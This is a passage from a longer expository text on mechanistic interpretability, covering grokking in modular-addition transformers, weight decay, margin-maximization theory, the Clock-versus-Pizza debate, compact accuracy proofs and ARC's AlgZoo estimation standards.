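Modular addition works like a clock, which drops multiples of 12, so three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a weight decay of 1. The network soon fitted the training pairs but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

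The weights showed how the trained network adds. Its first matrix places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, by storing the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times that 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The middle layers then combine the values for a and b using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the last matrices give each candidate answer c a score of roughly

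Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the frequencies in use

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With these five, equally weighted, the best wrong answer scores 2.59 and the correct answer scores 5.

Nanda and colleagues checked this reading in several ways. The matrix from neurons to scores was close to rank 10, with one direction for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency. The rest made up less than 0.55% of its norm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activation. The network did worse than random guessing when they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output. Keeping only those ten halved its loss, so the discarded part was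 mostly noise.

### What weight decay contributes

Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the scores, and the training loss with those frequencies removed, to see when the circles formed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs without using the frequencies. The circles then grew until about pass 9,400, while the sum of squared weights fell and accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers and the sum of squared weights dropped sharply. Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or some other regularisation.

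*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports an explanation of grokking by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay. The generalising circuit wins because it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. From this, they correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if training continues on too little data.

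The strength of the decay has a large effect on the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports these results for arithmetic modulo 97, with ten runs at each setting:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 |
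| 5 | 0 | – |

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived such a delay exactly for linear models, where only weight decay removes the part of the weights that does not affect the training predictions, like the leftover (4, −3) in the regression example. It fades over a time proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where β is the momentum, the share of the previous step that carries over into the next. Kim found that the delay in modular addition follows the same scaling.

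Decay is not strictly necessary, however. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained with Adam and no decay learned modular addition and subtraction while their L2 norm kept rising. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tries to reconcile the two findings. In ordinary runs, the network generalises at nearly the same norm, within 1–2% across different amounts of training data, but interventions show it can also generalise above or below that value. The norm therefore controls how long generalisation takes, but the network does not have to reach a particular norm to generalise.

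A rising norm does not rule out a bias towards large margins either, since the norm also grows without limit in the maximum-margin theorems.

### Why maximum margin produces waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that in one kind of network a margin bias leads to exactly this sort of encoding. Their network has one hidden layer that squares its inputs, and it gives answer c the score

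Σ (u_a + v_b)² w_c, summed over the neurons

where each neuron has its own lists of weights u, v and w. They measure the margin relative to the cube root of Σ‖neuron‖³, where ‖neuron‖ is the L2 norm of all the weights of one neuron. For a prime modulus p, at least 4(p − 1) neurons and a dataset of all p² pairs, every network of maximum margin has two properties:

- in each neuron, u, v and w are pure cosine waves of one shared frequency, and the phase of w is the sum of the phases of u and v;
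- every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

The first property arises because the margin is cubic in the strengths of the frequencies, while the norm is quadratic. Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, only the cross term 2u_a v_b of the square helps to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. A neuron's contribution to the margin is therefore a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. The norm limits the sum of the squared strengths. If a neuron divides its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each triple product by 2√2, so the two frequencies together contribute only 71% of what one would.

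The second property comes from adding up the neurons. With this norm, the neurons have a fixed total amplitude to divide among frequencies, so what counts is the gap between right and wrong answers per frequency. For p = 113 and equal weights, the gaps are:

| Frequencies used | Score of the right answer | Best wrong score | Gap per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| The five in the transformer | 5 | 2.59 | 0.48 |
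| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 1.01 |

With all 56, every wrong answer scores exactly −½, so none is closer to winning than another.

This is the strongest known case of a bias determining a readable encoding. Solutions without waves also give the correct output for every pair, but with smaller margins. The result even specifies a frequency for each neuron, whereas minimum norm in a linear hidden layer still allows the neurons to be rotated.

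The theorem's conditions are narrow, though. It describes global maxima, but the general theory guarantees only that gradient descent approaches a KKT point. Its norm also differs from that of weight decay. With squared activations, splitting a neuron into k equal copies while keeping the sum of squares fixed cuts the output by a factor of √k. An L2 penalty therefore favours a few large neurons, while the theorem's norm favours neither the single neuron nor the copies. In experiments with the matching norm, Morwani and colleagues found neurons with almost perfectly pure frequencies. With ReLUs and an ordinary L2 penalty, the main frequency held about 90% of the power in a typical neuron's input weights.

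The transformer that Nanda and colleagues read also used only 5 of its 56 frequencies, so it was far from the solution in the theorem. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that networks use far fewer frequencies once they have a trainable first embedding or a second hidden layer. The number then grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula gives four random frequencies a one-half probability of producing a margin of at least a tenth of the top score. Squaring the modulus doubles the number of frequencies required.

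Chance largely determines which frequency a neuron ends up with. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a lottery in two-layer networks, in which frequencies compete within each neuron and the winner depends on their starting size and how well their phases line up. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a solution made of waves could exist without training finding it. The paper starts from the statistics of the training data and explains why the waves appear in the gradients.

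### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have disagreed about what the network does with the waves, even where they all find them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. They gave the name Clock to the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, because it adds the two angles. When they replaced the learned attention with constant attention, the network seemed to use another procedure, which they called the Pizza.

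The Pizza averages the two points on the circle. For angles x and y, the average points in the direction (x + y)/2 or directly away from it, and its length is |cos((x − y)/2)|. A candidate answer at angle z then gets the score

|cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z)

The method's weakness comes from the first factor. On a clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre although their sums differ. With only one of its circles, the Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time. It used several circles so that some could separate pairs that others could not. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs of each isolated circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

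Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one procedure to the other. Some networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. Zhong and colleagues also found faint extra circles that contributed little to the answers and reached only 16.7% accuracy alone. They conjecture that these circles helped early in training and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. A reader who looked only at the embeddings could easily think the network still relied on them.

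Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are two different procedures. They note that a first-layer neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b before its ReLU. If the two waves have the same phase, all the neurons of one frequency depend on two numbers, cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y, which give the Pizza's average when halved. If the phases are independent, the neurons depend on four numbers. Neither case gives the Clock. When they analysed the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, the supposed Clock had the same two-dimensional pattern as the Pizza, and two directions explained over 99% of the variance.

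McCracken and colleagues offer a description that covers all these networks. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13 must leave remainder 10 on division by 91. Similarly, each neuron responds when the answer lies in a certain group of numbers, and adding up the outputs of many neurons leaves one answer that fits all the groups. A prime modulus has no exact groups of this kind, so the neurons use approximate ones.

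The newer papers make a good case that the networks share their first-layer features. They don't show that the networks are identical, since Zhong and colleagues had measured clear differences in how the outputs depend on a − b. Researchers agree more about the waves in these weights than about what to call the algorithm.

### Proving accuracy from the weights

A convincing reading can still leave out something that matters. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much a reading captures by using it to prove a lower bound on accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

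The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The matrix of attention scores between numbers has one singular value of about 7,800, and the next is about 13, so the matrix is almost exactly rank one. Its single strong direction corresponds to the size of a number. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a 30 alongside three 29s gets about 53% of the attention.

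Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy, but that takes a great deal of computation. Using the mechanism shortens the proof:

| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
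| Also treat all numbers well below the largest as one case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace the attention matrix and the direct path with low-rank approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |

The closer the attention matrix was to rank one, the higher the accuracy that proofs relying on this could establish. Low rank therefore helps with reading in a measurable way. (The experiment does not show that a training bias caused the low rank, since attending by size is a natural way to do this task.)

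Noise in the weights limited the shortest proofs. The attention matrix is a product of several trained matrices, each made up of a strong direction plus a little noise. The noise mostly cancels in the product, but a proof that doesn't multiply the matrices out must allow for the worst case, so its bound on the error is orders of magnitude too large. For example, a thousand errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 32, but if the signs are unknown, the bound has to be 1,000. With a rank-one approximation to each factor, the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such noise doesn't build up, and suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens.

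### AlgZoo and its two standards

ARC, which funded that work, now studies estimates of this kind. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for researchers who hope to understand networks completely. For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its performance by reasoning from its weights. It calls such an estimate mechanistic and judges it by two standards.

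The first is matching sampling, which means that a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy should be at least as good as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs typically give an error of about 0.2 percentage points. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always match sampling, given an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size.

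To prevent the explanation from just stating the answer, ARC requires the estimate to work for a range of randomly chosen questions about the network. The estimate must also not generalise from examples. If a network returns 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling suggests that it always does. A mechanistic estimate may count those hundred inputs, but any claim about the others must be justified by the weights.

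The second standard, surprise accounting, counts in bits everything that remains unexplained. Each yes-or-no fact that the explanation takes from the weights adds one bit, and a match to within one part in 2,048 adds eleven. Any gap between the estimate and the true accuracy adds more. For a full understanding, the total should be no larger than the number of bits training used to select the network.

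The networks that ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. They update their hidden neurons h with each number x by

h ← ReLU(Ah + Bx)

and a final matrix turns h into one score per position. ARC trained them with a small amount of weight decay.

The smallest network has two neurons and 10 parameters, and takes two numbers as input. A version that ARC built by hand shows how it works. After the first number, x₀, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After the second, x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The scores depend on the difference between these two values, x₁ − x₀, whose sign shows which number is smaller.

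The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less regular values. It divides the possible inputs into six regions, and in each the difference between its scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ with both coefficients positive. In four regions it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers the total of 40 bits a plausible match for the work done in training, and so counts the network as fully understood.

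Checking regions one by one does not scale. The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in its weights to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched sampling. ARC considers this network more or less understood, though with less confidence.

### Where 432 parameters are too many

The third network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Over the ten steps, its neurons can be on or off in up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, which is too many to check them all.

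ARC looked for meaningful neurons instead. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons. If their values are m and r, they follow approximately

m ← ReLU(m + r) and r ← ReLU(x − m − r)

For the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the pair starts at (0, 0) and becomes (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 2). Their sum is the largest number so far, and r is the amount by which the latest number raised it. Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair. Neuron 7 compares the latest number with the largest so far, while neurons 6 and 1 do the same but leave out one earlier number. That is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second largest number.

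ARC extended the idea into its own design, which has 22 neurons and one such maximum for each of the ten positions, and is right 99% of the time. The trained network has only 16 neurons and follows this design in part. Five of its neurons are readable, but most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC could not match these to neurons in its design. The approximations for the five readable neurons also have errors that grow as the neurons become more complicated. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate for this network that matched sampling.

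It published the problem as an open challenge. One reader has since found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The fit explains 99.2% of the variance, though less in some cases. The reader had not examined the other ten neurons or worked out how the network keeps track of positions. No full solution seems to have appeared.

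### Random networks without sampling

Progress has been faster on networks that have not been trained at all. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed how to estimate the average output of a particular random network without running it on any input. (An MLP is a network of fully connected layers.)

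The method passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer. For example, the mean and variance of a normally distributed input determine a ReLU's average output. The simplest version keeps little more than the averages, and the next adds the covariances between neurons. Higher versions add cumulants, statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution. These departures are small in a wide random network because each neuron sums many nearly independent contributions. With statistics up to order K, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

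Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their method needs about n times less computation than sampling when depth is fixed and the required accuracy is high. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but experiments with ReLUs gave consistent results. At a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

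The advantage is greatest for rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would usually include no such events.

This partly solves the problem that Gross and colleagues met, because truly random noise is predictable in aggregate. But trained weights are not independent random numbers. Wu and colleagues suggest separating them into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder. They think finding the structured part will probably require a record of the training run. ARC had already reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

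None of this would necessarily help a person to read the weights, since ARC intends these explanations, too, for algorithms.

### What the readable networks have in common

Size does not explain the difference. The transformer that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, while ARC's unexplained network has 432. Both were trained with weight decay, but ARC used only a little, so its network may be far from minimum norm. Nobody seems to have tested whether stronger decay would make the other 11 neurons easier to read.

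Part of the difference is that ARC's standard is far stricter. Nanda and colleagues accepted an account that leaves 79 of 512 neurons without a good single-frequency description, and they did not try to predict the network's accuracy from that account alone.

But the readable networks also divide into parts that can be studied separately. In modular addition, this division comes from the task. Adding 1 to an input turns each circle by a fixed angle, so the network processes each frequency separately until it adds up the scores, and understanding one frequency is enough to understand the rest. In the transformers that find the largest number, one direction accounts for almost all the attention. Neurons 2 and 4 in ARC's network are readable because their connections from the other neurons are close to zero.

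Finding the second-largest number has a symmetry too, since the order of the inputs doesn't affect which number is second-largest. But a network that reads its inputs one at a time must treat early and late numbers differently, which probably hides the symmetry in the weights. The readable design for this task also needs 726 weights, while the trained network has 432. With only 16 neurons, training found a solution that works fairly well, but most of it does not separate into parts that anyone has recognised.
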